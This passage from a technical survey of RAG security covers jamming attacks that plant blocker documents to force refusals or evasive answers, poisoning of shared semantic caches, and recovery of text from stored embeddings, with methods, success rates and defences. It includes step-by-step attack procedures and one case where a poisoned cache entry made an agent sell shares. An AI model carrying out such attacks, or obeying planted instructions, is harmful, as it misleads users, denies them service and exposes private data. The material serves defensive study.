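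The third method, black-box optimisation, needs neither an instruction nor a second language model. It does require the attacker to query the system and keep editing the planted document:

1. The attacker starts with 50 exclamation marks after the question.
2. They pick one of the 50 positions at random and try 32 replacement tokens there.
3. For each version, they update the document, ask the target question and record the answer.
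4. They keep the version whose answer is closest in meaning to the target refusal, and repeat.

Step 4 chooses the version b* as follows:

b* = argmax over b of sim(E(A_b), E(R))

A_b is the system's answer when the store holds version b, and R is the target refusal. E is an embedding model the attacker chooses, which doesn't have to match the target system's. The search ends when "I don't know" appears in the answer, when 100 rounds pass without a change, or after 1,000 rounds.

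A blocker took an average of 160 rounds to make, or roughly 5,100 edits and as many questions. That is quick on a test system but slow on a real one, which has to index each edit before it affects the answer. If this delay were 74 seconds per edit, as in one of the ConfusedPilot tests, a single blocker would take more than four days. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers would be limited to far fewer questions.

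### Success rates on six models

A question counts as jammed if the system answered it before the attack, correctly or not, and doesn't answer it afterwards. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, and a text search for "I don't know" caught some refusals it missed. In a manual check of more than 100 replies, people agreed with the model's judgement over 90% of the time.

The experiments used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, two embedding models (GTR-base and Contriever) and six language models. The system retrieved five passages per question. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with Contriever, when the target refusal was a lack of information:

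| Language model | Explicit instruction | Written by GPT-4 | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

Across all the settings, optimised blockers succeeded 28% to 73% of the time. Instructions were less dependable for the two refusals other than "lack of information". On Mistral, their success rate fell from 82% to 21% and 23%, while optimised blockers achieved 45% and 35%. With Contriever and the "lack of information" refusal, instructions succeeded more often than optimised blockers on MS-MARCO for all six models, so the paper oversimplifies when it describes optimisation as worse than instructions on Natural Questions but better on MS-MARCO. The choice of refusal seems to matter at least as much as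 the dataset.

The system's prompt probably helped the attacker. It told the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient and not to use any other knowledge. Many companies would want such a rule to prevent invented answers, but it means a blocker only has to make the passages look inadequate.

A blocker takes one of the five places for retrieved passages, so the loss of a genuine passage might explain some of the refusals. To test this, Shafran and colleagues retrieved only four genuine passages and planted no blocker. At most 10% of questions went unanswered as a result, so the blocker's text caused most of the refusals.

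Planting more blockers weakened the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell from 66% with one blocker to 44% with two. The attacker had optimised each blocker separately, and Shafran and colleagues suspect that the blockers interfered with each other.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can't edit a document thousands of times on the real system could prepare the blocker on a copy. This mostly fails if the copy uses a different language model. Blockers optimised against one of the six models jammed another between 0% and 19% of the time, even with the same documents and embedding model. Against eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 0% to 13%.

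Optimising directly against a proprietary model worked better. The success rate was 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 10% for GPT-4o and 30% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each figure comes from only 10 questions, so 10% and 30% differ by two questions.

### Jamming and safety scores

Shafran and colleagues argue that common safety scores don't measure resistance to jamming, and that models with higher scores may even be easier to jam. They compared their results with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and robustness, among other things. Of the three models they could compare, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy and the least likely to produce toxic text, but blockers jammed it most often. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to avoid anything that might be harmful is easier to trick into treating a harmless question as dangerous.

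The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and the benchmark tested a modified version of one of them, Mistral. The models also ranked in different orders on other benchmarks. Caution about harmful content can't fully explain the results either. On Llama-2-7B, blockers meant to trigger a safety refusal succeeded 63% to 72% of the time, but those meant to make the model say it lacked information succeeded nearly as often, 58% to 65% of the time.

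A benchmark that rewards a model for refusing harmful requests doesn't measure whether a planted passage can make the model refuse a harmless one. Measuring that requires testing the model on ordinary questions with a poisoned store.

### Perplexity, paraphrasing and larger k

Perplexity filtering, which was weak against PoisonedRAG's fluent passages, worked well against optimised blockers because they contain strings of unrelated tokens. The blockers' average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for genuine passages. The paper gives the AUC as 0.05, presumably with the two groups reversed, so the separation is equivalent to an AUC of 0.95. Blockers written as an instruction or by GPT-4 read normally, so a perplexity filter would mostly miss them.

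Paraphrasing the question cut the success rate of optimised blockers to between 2% and 16%, even though the search still returned most of them. It also caused the clean system to stop answering 5% to 14% of questions and to start answering a similar share that it had not answered before. In one case, GPT-4 paraphrased a question about the Hindu festival of Holi by translating it into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B took it to be about Passover. Paraphrasing every stored document brought jamming below 10%, but this is expensive and alters the text the system is supposed to rely on.

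Retrieving more passages was a less effective defense. Raising the number of passages from 5 to 10 lowered the attack's success rate from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna-7B.

Shafran and colleagues also tested two methods that train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. They conclude that the first, StruQ, defeats instruction-based blockers, but this is true only for Llama-3-8B and Mistral. On the older Llama-7B, the success rate of these blockers stayed the same or rose. StruQ also made most optimised blockers more effective. The second method, SecAlign, reduced the success rate of instruction-based blockers to 0–10% and that of optimised blockers to 5–20%, although its training may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. These tests used only 20 questions.

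A later benchmark reaches different conclusions about the cheap defences. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran all three kinds of blocker against GPT-4o-mini. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Defence | Explicit instruction | Written by another model | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87% | 59% |
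| Paraphrasing | 88% | 97% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 85% | 88% | 63% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 11% | 11% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| InstructRAG | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the number of planted texts. The benchmark lets the attacker plant several per question and, judging by its retrieval scores, these texts sometimes filled all five places. That would explain why texts written by another model did so much better than in the original experiments. It doesn't explain why the perplexity filter missed the optimised blockers, which could be due to a more lenient threshold.

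InstructRAG and AstuteRAG change how the model uses the retrieved passages, and TrustRAG combines such changes with filtering. RobustRAG's result makes sense because it doesn't count votes from groups that reply "I don't know", so a blocker can't outvote a genuine answer. But these questions are about public facts, so AstuteRAG can fall back on what the model already knows.

Blockers also did badly when the store held many correct texts. Zhang and colleagues added passages containing the right answers to each dataset, in medium and large amounts. The success rate of all three kinds of blocker fell to at most 13% with the medium addition and at most 5% with the large one, largely because genuine passages pushed the planted ones out of the top five. A company can't easily do this for a policy that appears in only one document, and storing many copies of the policy would make every update harder.

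### Later attacks on availability

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that uses the model's safety training to block answers to harmless questions. The attacker plants text containing a request that the model should refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions, along with wording that shifts the model's attention from the user's question to that request. The model then refuses to answer. The attacker doesn't need to query the system.

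MutedRAG, using one planted text per question, jammed GPT-4 on 79% of HotpotQA questions but only about 25% of those from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. It jammed Llama-2-7B on 97% of questions from HotpotQA, 69% from Natural Questions and 58% from MS-MARCO. These tests covered thousands of questions per dataset, far more than the 100 that most of these papers use.

An attacker who knows the retriever can also group similar questions and write one text for each group. This saves effort but misses more questions. On MS-MARCO, the shared texts reached only about 43% of the target questions, although Llama-2-7B refused to answer 78% of the questions they reached.

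Another approach jams any question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks, all of which require knowledge of the retriever. AgentPoison succeeded at least 99% of the time on four datasets but never on the fifth. BadRAG succeeded 0% to 35% of the time and Phantom never did, despite better results in their original papers.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* describes DEJA, an attack designed to produce fluent answers that discuss the subject without committing to anything, rather than open refusals. For example, if asked where the song "Hotel California" came from, the system might talk about the song at length and then explain that sources conflict. The attacker has a language model write several versions of the planted text and scores the usefulness of the answer each one produces. The target score is 3, between a refusal (below 2) and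 an informative answer (4 or above). The model then combines and revises the best versions for up to 10 rounds.

With GTR-base as the retriever, DEJA produced such answers to between 80% and 98% of the target questions, and open refusals to at most 14%. It also got past the simple defences:

- On Natural Questions, the planted texts had an average perplexity of 12, compared with 29 for genuine passages.
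- Paraphrasing the questions lowered the success rate from 97% to 91% on the same dataset, using Contriever.
- Raising k from 4 to 10 increased it from 86% to 92% on Mistral-7B.

The high success rates warrant some caution because the same score guided the attack and measured its success. The paper did check the scores against human ratings and other models.

### Whether newer models resist better

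The evidence doesn't show that newer or stronger models consistently resist these attacks better. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 resisted MutedRAG better than GPT-3.5 on all three datasets. But Vicuna-33B, a much weaker model overall, did better than GPT-4 on HotpotQA and almost as well on MS-MARCO. Llama-3.1-8B was newer than the other models in the original experiments and among the easiest to jam. Zhang and colleagues tested 10 more recent models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found all of them substantially vulnerable to poisoned passages. Claude resisted noticeably better, but mainly against attacks that plant a false answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports that DEJA's texts also worked unchanged on proprietary models, in limited tests on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

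The newest models in these four papers date from 2025, so it is unclear how well the leading models of late 2026 resist jamming. Better reasoning could help a model detect that one passage contradicts four others. But developers also want models to express uncertainty when sources conflict, and DEJA exploits that behavior.

### Why operators may miss it

A refusal is harder to recognize as an attack than a false answer, because it makes no factual claim that an operator can compare with the source documents. RAG systems also refuse questions often, so one more unanswered question about parental leave would hardly stand out. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the clean systems failed to answer between 7% and 51% of questions, depending on the model and data. Suo and colleagues had to discard 43% of their HotpotQA questions for the same reason.

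The employee is also unlikely to report it. She would probably assume that nobody had uploaded the policy and email HR instead. Vague answers are even harder to spot, because a monitor that counts refusals will miss them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* ran standard safety classifiers on DEJA's output and detected almost no refusals.

A blocker leaves some evidence in the logs if the system records the retrieved passages. If those passages include the genuine leave policy and the assistant still replies that it has no information, something is wrong, although the cause may be an overcautious model rather than an attack. Removing one passage at a time and asking again would show whether a single document is responsible. An optimised blocker should also leave a record of thousands of near-identical questions and edits to the same document.

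### A separate category or poisoning with another goal

Classifications differ on where jamming belongs. OWASP's 2026 entry lists it separately from poisoning, while Zhang and colleagues treat denial of service as a type of poisoning. Xu and colleagues classify an attack's method and goal separately, so they list blocker documents and MutedRAG under knowledge poisoning, with availability as the goal. Tran and colleagues sort attacks by whether they harm accuracy, fairness or privacy, so attacks that cause refusals have no obvious category.

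An attack's name is not a reliable guide to its classification either. DenialRAG (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) harms integrity, although its name suggests denial of service. Its planted document mentions the correct answer, denies it and argues for a false one.

Jamming is a form of poisoning by method, because the attacker needs the same access and plants the document at the same stage. PoisonedRAG becomes a jamming attack if its target answer is changed to a refusal. A separate label is still useful because the same defence can perform very differently against the two goals. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on Natural Questions, InstructRAG cut the success rate of the three kinds of blocker to 7% or less, but attacks that planted a false answer still succeeded 36% to 62% of the time. A likely reason is that a false answer gives the model an alternative to the true answer it finds in another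 passage, and a blocker does not.

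## Poisoned semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns them when later users ask similar questions, without calling the language model. Any false answer in the cache therefore reaches those users word for word. A planted document, by contrast, may have no effect, because the model reads it alongside other passages and may ignore it. Cache poisoning is an attack on integrity, and the attacker only needs to be able to ask the system questions.

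### How a cache reuses an answer

The cache embeds each new question q and finds the most similar question it has stored, k. It returns the answer stored with k if:

cos(E(q), E(k)) ≥ τ

E is the embedding model and τ is the similarity threshold. If no stored question is close enough, the language model answers as usual, and the cache saves the new question with its answer.

Suppose a company sets the threshold at 0.90. One employee has asked "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" and the cache holds the correct answer, 16 weeks. Adoptive parents get only 12. Three colleagues then ask related questions, with these invented scores:

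| New question | Similarity | Cache returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is parental leave? | 0.96 | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| How many weeks do I get if I adopt? | 0.93 | 16 weeks | 12 weeks |
| How much time off do new parents have? | 0.91 | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |

The first and third are legitimate hits, and the second is a false one. A threshold of 0.95 would reject the false hit but also the third question. No threshold can accept the third and reject the second, because the second scores higher.

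Real caches have the same problem. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a cache with a default threshold of 0.90, where "weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94 and can sensibly share an answer. But when Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed real prompts at the same threshold with no attacker involved, many hits were invalid. Only 15.8% were valid for prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 14.2% for web searches and 53.3% for classification tasks. These results come from one embedding model, e5, and a threshold of 0.90 can be stricter with another model.

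### How one user's entry reaches another

Wu, Wang and colleagues presented *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They describe their work as the first in-depth demonstration that attackers can poison semantic caches. Whether it was first is hard to judge, because Wu, Ying and colleagues reported a similar attack at the same conference in *Cache Me, Catch You*, with a 75% rate of poisoned hits at a threshold of 0.8.

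The attacker in the first paper is an ordinary user who can send questions and see the replies. They can't write to the cache, see other people's questions or change the language model, and they don't need to know which embedding model the cache uses. The cache does have to share its entries between users. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a question that other people are likely to ask, perhaps about breaking news.
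2. They send a query that contains this question and some extra text, which leads the model to give the answer they want.
3. The model answers, and the cache stores the query with the false answer.
4. The attacker asks the plain question to check that the false answer comes back.
5. Another user asks the question, the attacker's query is the closest match, and the cache returns the false answer.

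The stored query's embedding stays close to that of the target question because the query contains that question, much as a PoisonedRAG passage does. The text the attacker adds can be a direct request, invented background material or an instruction to ignore the question. The attacker controls the whole query and can try again if the model doesn't give the reply they want.

A cached entry from another user's similar question can block the attack. The cache may answer the attacker's query from that entry and store nothing new, or it may rank that entry above the attacker's. The attacker can wait for the older entry to expire or, if the cache has limited size, push it out by sending many unrelated questions. GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest first.

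### Success rates on GPTCache and three clouds

Wu and colleagues tested GPTCache and the caches that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer to companies building AI services. GPTCache selects the five closest stored questions by their embeddings, then scores them with a second model. The cloud services use the same embedding model for both steps. The threshold was 0.75 for Amazon's cache and 0.8 for the others.

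The researchers ran the cloud tests on their own installations, so no real customer received a poisoned answer. They made 500 attempts in each case, with 1,000 other questions in the cache. These are the black-box success rates for text answers:

| Extra text in the attacker's query | AWS Bedrock | Alibaba Higress | Azure | GPTCache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 92% | 85% | 84% |
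| Background material | 76% | 77% | 90% | 78% |
| Instruction to ignore the question | 87% | 93% | 91% | 94% |

The attack worked even when victims worded their questions differently from the attacker. Wu and colleagues generated 20 variations of each of 20 target questions, and 95.7% of the variations returned the poisoned answer. In the white-box version, where the attacker tunes the query to the embedding model, the rate was lower, at 70%, because the tuning fits the query too closely to one wording.

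A poisoned entry may not last long. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, and Wu and colleagues applied the same limit to AWS and Azure, which have no default. To keep the entry in the cache, an attacker would have to resend the query about 8,600 times a day, which they estimate would cost $0.90 on Alibaba's service. The entry does harm only if someone asks the question while it is cached. That is likely for a trending topic on a large search service, but unlikely for a question about parental leave at one company.

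*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the cloud results with a separate attack, CacheAttack, which starts from a malicious prompt on an unrelated subject and adds text that moves the prompt's embedding close to that of the victim's question. The cache matched the two 78% to 81% of the time on AWS and 87% to 88% on Azure. In a test with a financial agent, a victim asked about market news and the agent reused the attacker's entry, which contained an order to sell 5,000 shares. The agent placed the order from the victim's account.

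Alibaba told Wu and colleagues that the risk was real and promised to add a warning to the documentation for its cache plugin. AWS and Microsoft acknowledged the report and were still investigating when the paper appeared. According to *Cache Me, Catch You*, GPTCache's developers adopted some of the paper's proposed mitigations and fixed the vulnerability. The fix may not cover every variant, because a later test with GPTCache in *Similarity Is Not Validity* still produced poisoned hits until the researchers added their own filter.

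### Why a cache differs from a document store

When an employee's question retrieves a planted document, the model processes the two together, perhaps alongside genuine passages that contradict the document. A poisoned cache instead returns an answer the model generated earlier for the attacker's query. The model never receives the employee's question, so it cannot compare sources, express doubt or refuse.

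Defences that change how the model uses retrieved passages, such as RobustRAG, therefore have no effect once the cache finds a match. But the attacker's entry has to be the single best match, whereas a planted document only needs to rank in the top-k.

How much cache poisoning differs from ordinary document poisoning depends on what the cache stores. Wu and colleagues note that some systems cache the retrieved documents instead of the answer. The model still reads those documents with the new question, so the attack looks more like document poisoning.

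### Raising the threshold

Raising the similarity threshold is the simplest defence. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the attack's success rate hardly changed until the threshold passed 0.95, then fell sharply. This is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. The black-box queries had an average similarity of only 0.87 to their targets, so a threshold of 0.90 should already have rejected many of them.

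Whatever the exact figure, a strict threshold also rejects honest rewordings, which are the reason for having a semantic cache. *Similarity Is Not Validity* measures this trade-off by adjusting each defence to reject about 5% of valid hits, then counting how many poisoned entries it blocks:

| Defence | Fluent rewrites | Attack by Wu and colleagues | CacheAttack | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
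| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Secret text added to every question | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | none |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

In the fluent-rewrite attack, which the researchers designed themselves, the query reads like a normal question but steers the model to a wrong answer. Raising the similarity threshold works well against CacheAttack but poorly against queries built around the target question.

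Adding secret text before embedding makes embeddings harder to predict, but it has a similar weakness. The cache adds the same text to the attacker's query and the victim's question, so similar questions still mostly have similar embeddings. The evidence is mixed even against CacheAttack, where *From Similarity to Vulnerability* found that this defence lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

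### Checking the match a second time

Checking the attacker's query alone doesn't work well. Wu and colleagues combined three prompt injection classifiers. Together, these caught 95% of the black-box queries that included an instruction to ignore the question, but none of those that included background material. A perplexity filter caught all the black-box queries, but on average only 22% of the queries it flagged were malicious.

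Checking whether the stored answer fits the new question worked better. This method calculates the perplexity of the answer given that question, so an answer about Mount Fuji looks suspicious when the user asked for the world's highest mountain. It caught 81% to 85% of the black-box attacks, and 82% to 93% of its alarms were correct. It is weaker on open questions, such as which virtual-reality headset is best, because an advertisement for an obscure brand is still a natural reply.

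In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compare them with the start of the stored one. If the two differ too much, the model answers the question in full. In their main tests, this cut the attack hit rate from 79–95% to at most 4%, while still accepting 85% to 93% of honest rewordings. They estimate that the cache would keep 73% to 97% of its computing savings.

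LaCache blocked far fewer attacks in the table above, probably because of the kind of false answer used. The main tests by Liang and colleagues used advertisements, refusals and other replies that differ greatly from the genuine answer. "You get 26 weeks of leave" is almost identical to "You get 16 weeks of leave", and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such subtle changes. An attacker can also make the model give the true answer first and the malicious content later. This worked in 17% of attempts, although the malicious content often contradicted the true answer.

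A language model that judges every match does better against fluent attacks, but it takes 4.4 seconds per hit, which removes much of the speed a cache is meant to provide.

The deletion check, which doesn't call a model, removes parts of the stored query and measures whether the rest is closer to the new question. Removing words from a genuine rewording usually makes it less similar to the question, while removing the attacker's extra text makes it more similar. The check then tests whether the removed text influenced the stored answer, to avoid rejecting harmless additions such as "please answer briefly".

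This is the strongest result in the comparison, though it comes from the researchers who built the check. They also tested the check against attackers who knew about it, and the most successful got a poisoned answer through in 8.7% of attempts. On the LMArena prompts, the check rejected 30.6% of all hits, but most of the rejected hits were invalid.

### What separate caches cost

Giving every user a separate cache stops the attack on other users completely, because the attacker can poison only their own answers. It also removes most of the reuse. If u users each ask the same question r times, and the entries don't expire, the caches avoid these shares of calls to the model:

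shared cache: (ur − 1) / ur

separate caches: (r − 1) / r

If 1,000 employees each ask once about parental leave, a shared cache avoids 99.9% of the model calls, because only the first question reaches the model. A separate cache for each employee avoids none of them, or 50% if every employee asks twice.

Real traffic falls between these cases. In web search logs, *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) finds that 96% of queries are reusable when at least 20 queries in the log have the same meaning, while 30% of all queries have no equivalent in the log. Reuse therefore comes mainly from popular questions, which different people presumably ask. *MeanCache* (2024) found that about 31% of ChatGPT queries resembled an earlier one by the same user, so Wu and colleagues' claim that single users rarely repeat themselves seems too strong. A personal cache could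 avoid up to a third of the calls, but it would avoid almost none if entries expired after 10 seconds, since few people repeat a question that quickly.

One compromise is to share a cache only among people who trust each other. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), which studies what one customer can learn from another's cached requests, recommends separating caches by trust domain, such as a customer or a team, but notes that finer divisions reduce reuse. A separate cache for each company would keep most of the saving on the parental leave question and shut out attackers from other companies. It would not stop an employee like Eve in ConfusedPilot, who has a legitimate account and shares the cache with the colleagues she wants to mislead.

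## Recovering text from stored vectors

Embedding inversion can reconstruct a text from its vector, although some organisations treat embeddings as anonymous. The attack harms confidentiality, and the attacker only has to read the stored vectors, which is possible if, for instance, the database doesn't check who is connecting. The attack doesn't change the store or the answers, so users see no sign of it.

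Early attacks required millions of example texts paired with their vectors, as well as access to the embedding model that produced the stolen vectors. Newer attacks drop one or both of these requirements but usually recover the text less accurately.

### The Vec2Text loop

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, the attack against which most later ones are compared. It treats inversion as a search for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen vector:

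x̂ = argmax over x of cos(E(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, E is the embedding model and x̂ is the attacker's best reconstruction. The attacker can't try every text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2Text instead trains two language models, an inverter that makes a first guess and a corrector that improves it:

1. The inverter writes a guess from the stolen vector alone.
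2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
3. The corrector receives the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a revised text.
4. The attacker embeds the revision and repeats the correction, up to 50 times.

Morris and colleagues show the loop working on a Wikipedia sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass:

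| Guess | Date of birth | Place | Description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess has every fact right and lacks only a comma. If the similarity is 1.00, the attacker can be almost certain that the reconstruction is exact, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding.

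Most of the corrector's accuracy comes from comparing the embedding of each guess with the stolen vector. In one test, the corrector recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that revised its guesses without embedding them recovered only 4%.

To get the best results, the attacker keeps the eight most promising guesses in each round and tries eight revisions of each. That makes 64 candidates per round and up to 3,200 queries to the embedding model for one stolen vector. If the model is a public service, the victim sees none of these queries, because they don't go to the victim's database.

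### Recovery by text length

Morris and colleagues trained one version of Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. They trained two others on web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The last column gives F1, the word-overlap score from 0 to 100:

| Embedding model | Average length | Exact, one guess per round | Exact, eight guesses kept | F1, eight guesses kept |
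|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 41% | 92% | 99 |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 15% | 61% | 96 |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 3% | 8% | 84 |

The often-quoted 92% figure for Vec2Text applies to one open model, short texts and the most thorough search. For longer texts, Vec2Text still recovered most of the words but rarely the whole passage.

On unfamiliar text, too, Vec2Text recovered short passages more accurately than long ones. It exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, but its F1 score was only 52 on news articles cut to 128 tokens.

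*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an independent reproduction, reported similar scores after one round of correction. On 32-token texts, F1 was 79 for GTR-base, compared with 80 in the original, and 71 for ada-002, compared with 77.

### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital notes with the real names removed. They used a version with invented names inserted, cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. The inverter had been trained on Wikipedia, not medical records.

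The attack recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, but only 26% of the clinical notes exactly. It was good at common clinical words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific descriptions such as "hypoxic".

One note concerned an infant named Rhona Arntson, who remained on a breathing tube. Vec2Text changed the surname to "Arpson" and garbled the abbreviations, but kept the first name and the breathing tube. This is a failure under exact-match scoring, although anyone who knew the family could probably identify the child.

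### What the recovery measures capture

Exact match, word overlap and leaked names can therefore give very different impressions of the same attack. Suppose a store holds the sentence "Ana Silva gets 26 weeks of parental leave." None of these three invented reconstructions matches it exactly:

| Reconstruction | F1 | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva gets 16 weeks of parental leave | 88 | who gets leave, but the wrong length |
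| Silva will be away for half a year with a new baby | 10 | nearly everything |
| Staff get 16 weeks of parental leave | 53 | nothing about her |

F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences, so the third reconstruction scores 2 × 4 / (8 + 7) = 0.53, or 53 on a 100-point scale. This is far higher than the second reconstruction's score, even though the third reveals much less.

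Other overlap measures have the same weakness. BLEU counts matching runs of words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Counting leaked names is more useful to a privacy officer, but it misses a diagnosis or a salary. Some papers have a language model judge whether the reconstruction reveals anything. This allows for paraphrases, but the result depends on how strict the judge is.

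### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, as well as on GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five rounds of correction and one guess per round. These are the exact-match rates, ignoring capital letters:

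| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 15% | 32% | 47% |
| General instructions | 11% | 19% | 25% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| Short pieces of code | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The newer models were therefore no safer than GTR-base in this test. The rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 92%, because the texts were different and the search was much shorter.

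The health-related texts were requests that people might type into a chatbot, not patient records. Many probably followed stock patterns that are easy to guess, such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack with the wrong vector or with none, so their experiment can't show how much of the recovered text came from the vector and how much the language model could have produced without it.

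Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs. The attacker only has to do this training once and can then use the trained models on any store that uses the same embedding model.

### Fewer training examples

According to *ALGEN* (2025), earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and five million texts with their vectors, and an attacker may not be able to collect millions. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) had already removed the need to query the victim's embedding model by building a substitute model, but this required a leaked set of texts and their vectors.

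ALGEN trains a text generator on public data embedded with the attacker's own model. It then learns a matrix that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's embedding space. About 1,000 texts paired with the victim's vectors for them are enough to learn this matrix, but the reconstructed text is much less accurate than that of a fully trained Vec2Text.

### Zero2Text

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, remove both the training and the leaked examples. The attacker needs one stolen vector and permission to query the embedding model that made it. A ready-made language model writes the reconstruction one token at a time:

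1. The language model proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds the resulting texts on their own computer with a different embedding model, and converts those vectors into an estimate of what the victim's model would have produced.
3. They send only the most promising texts to the victim's model, and fewer in each round.
4. They use the replies to improve the conversion, then rank all the candidates again by how natural they are and how close they come to the stolen vector.
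5. They keep the 10 best texts and move on to the next token.

The conversion is a matrix W, chosen to minimise:

Σ ‖aᵢW − bᵢ‖² + 0.1 ‖W‖²

For each text sent to the victim's model, aᵢ is the vector from the attacker's model and bᵢ is the vector from the victim's. The second term keeps the numbers in W small, which prevents the conversion from fitting a few examples too closely. Because the attacker fits a new W for every stolen vector, the subject of the text makes little difference.

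The attack used an average of 2,180 queries per text in tests on text-embedding-3-small, with reconstructions limited to 32 tokens. Most queries were only a few words long, so the total was about 13,900 tokens per text. At the 2023 price Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's embeddings, that would cost about $0.0014. Recovering a million texts would cost around $1,400 but require more than two billion queries, which the provider might well notice.

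Zero2Text recovers the subject better than the wording. Its ROUGE-L scores ranged from 17 to 26 out of 100 across two datasets and four embedding models. In one example, it recovered the name BACnet and its description as a communication protocol for building automation. It missed the reference to the heating and ventilation industry and added a claim that BACnet is the most widely used protocol of its kind.

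In the same tests, ALGEN scored 14 to 16 and Vec2Text 8 to 9, but Kim and colleagues trained Vec2Text on 1,000 examples instead of the millions it was designed for. The comparison shows which attack works best with little data, but it doesn't show that Zero2Text beats a fully trained Vec2Text.

### Masked diffusion

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that requires no queries while it runs. The attacker starts with 32 blank positions, and a model trained to fill them uses the stolen vector to predict all the tokens at once. In one version, the 5% of tokens predicted with the least confidence are then blanked out and predicted again. The attack takes eight passes through the attacker's own model.

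The attacker must first train a separate model for each embedding model, using two million texts and the vectors that the embedding model produces for them. Once trained, the attacker's model can reconstruct text "given only an embedding vector", as Xiao wrote when announcing the work.

The paper reports that the attack recovered 76% to 81% of tokens correctly, depending on the embedding model. Xiao warns that these figures come from the training data, so they don't measure how well the attack works on new texts. The best exact-match rate was 13%. A language model that did not use the vector got 2% of tokens right, so the vector contributed a great deal.

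Xiao attributes the gap between this attack and Vec2Text to a lack of feedback. The diffusion model never embeds its reconstruction to compare it with the stolen vector, so it can't correct the reconstruction as Vec2Text does.

### vec2vec: when the embedding model is unknown

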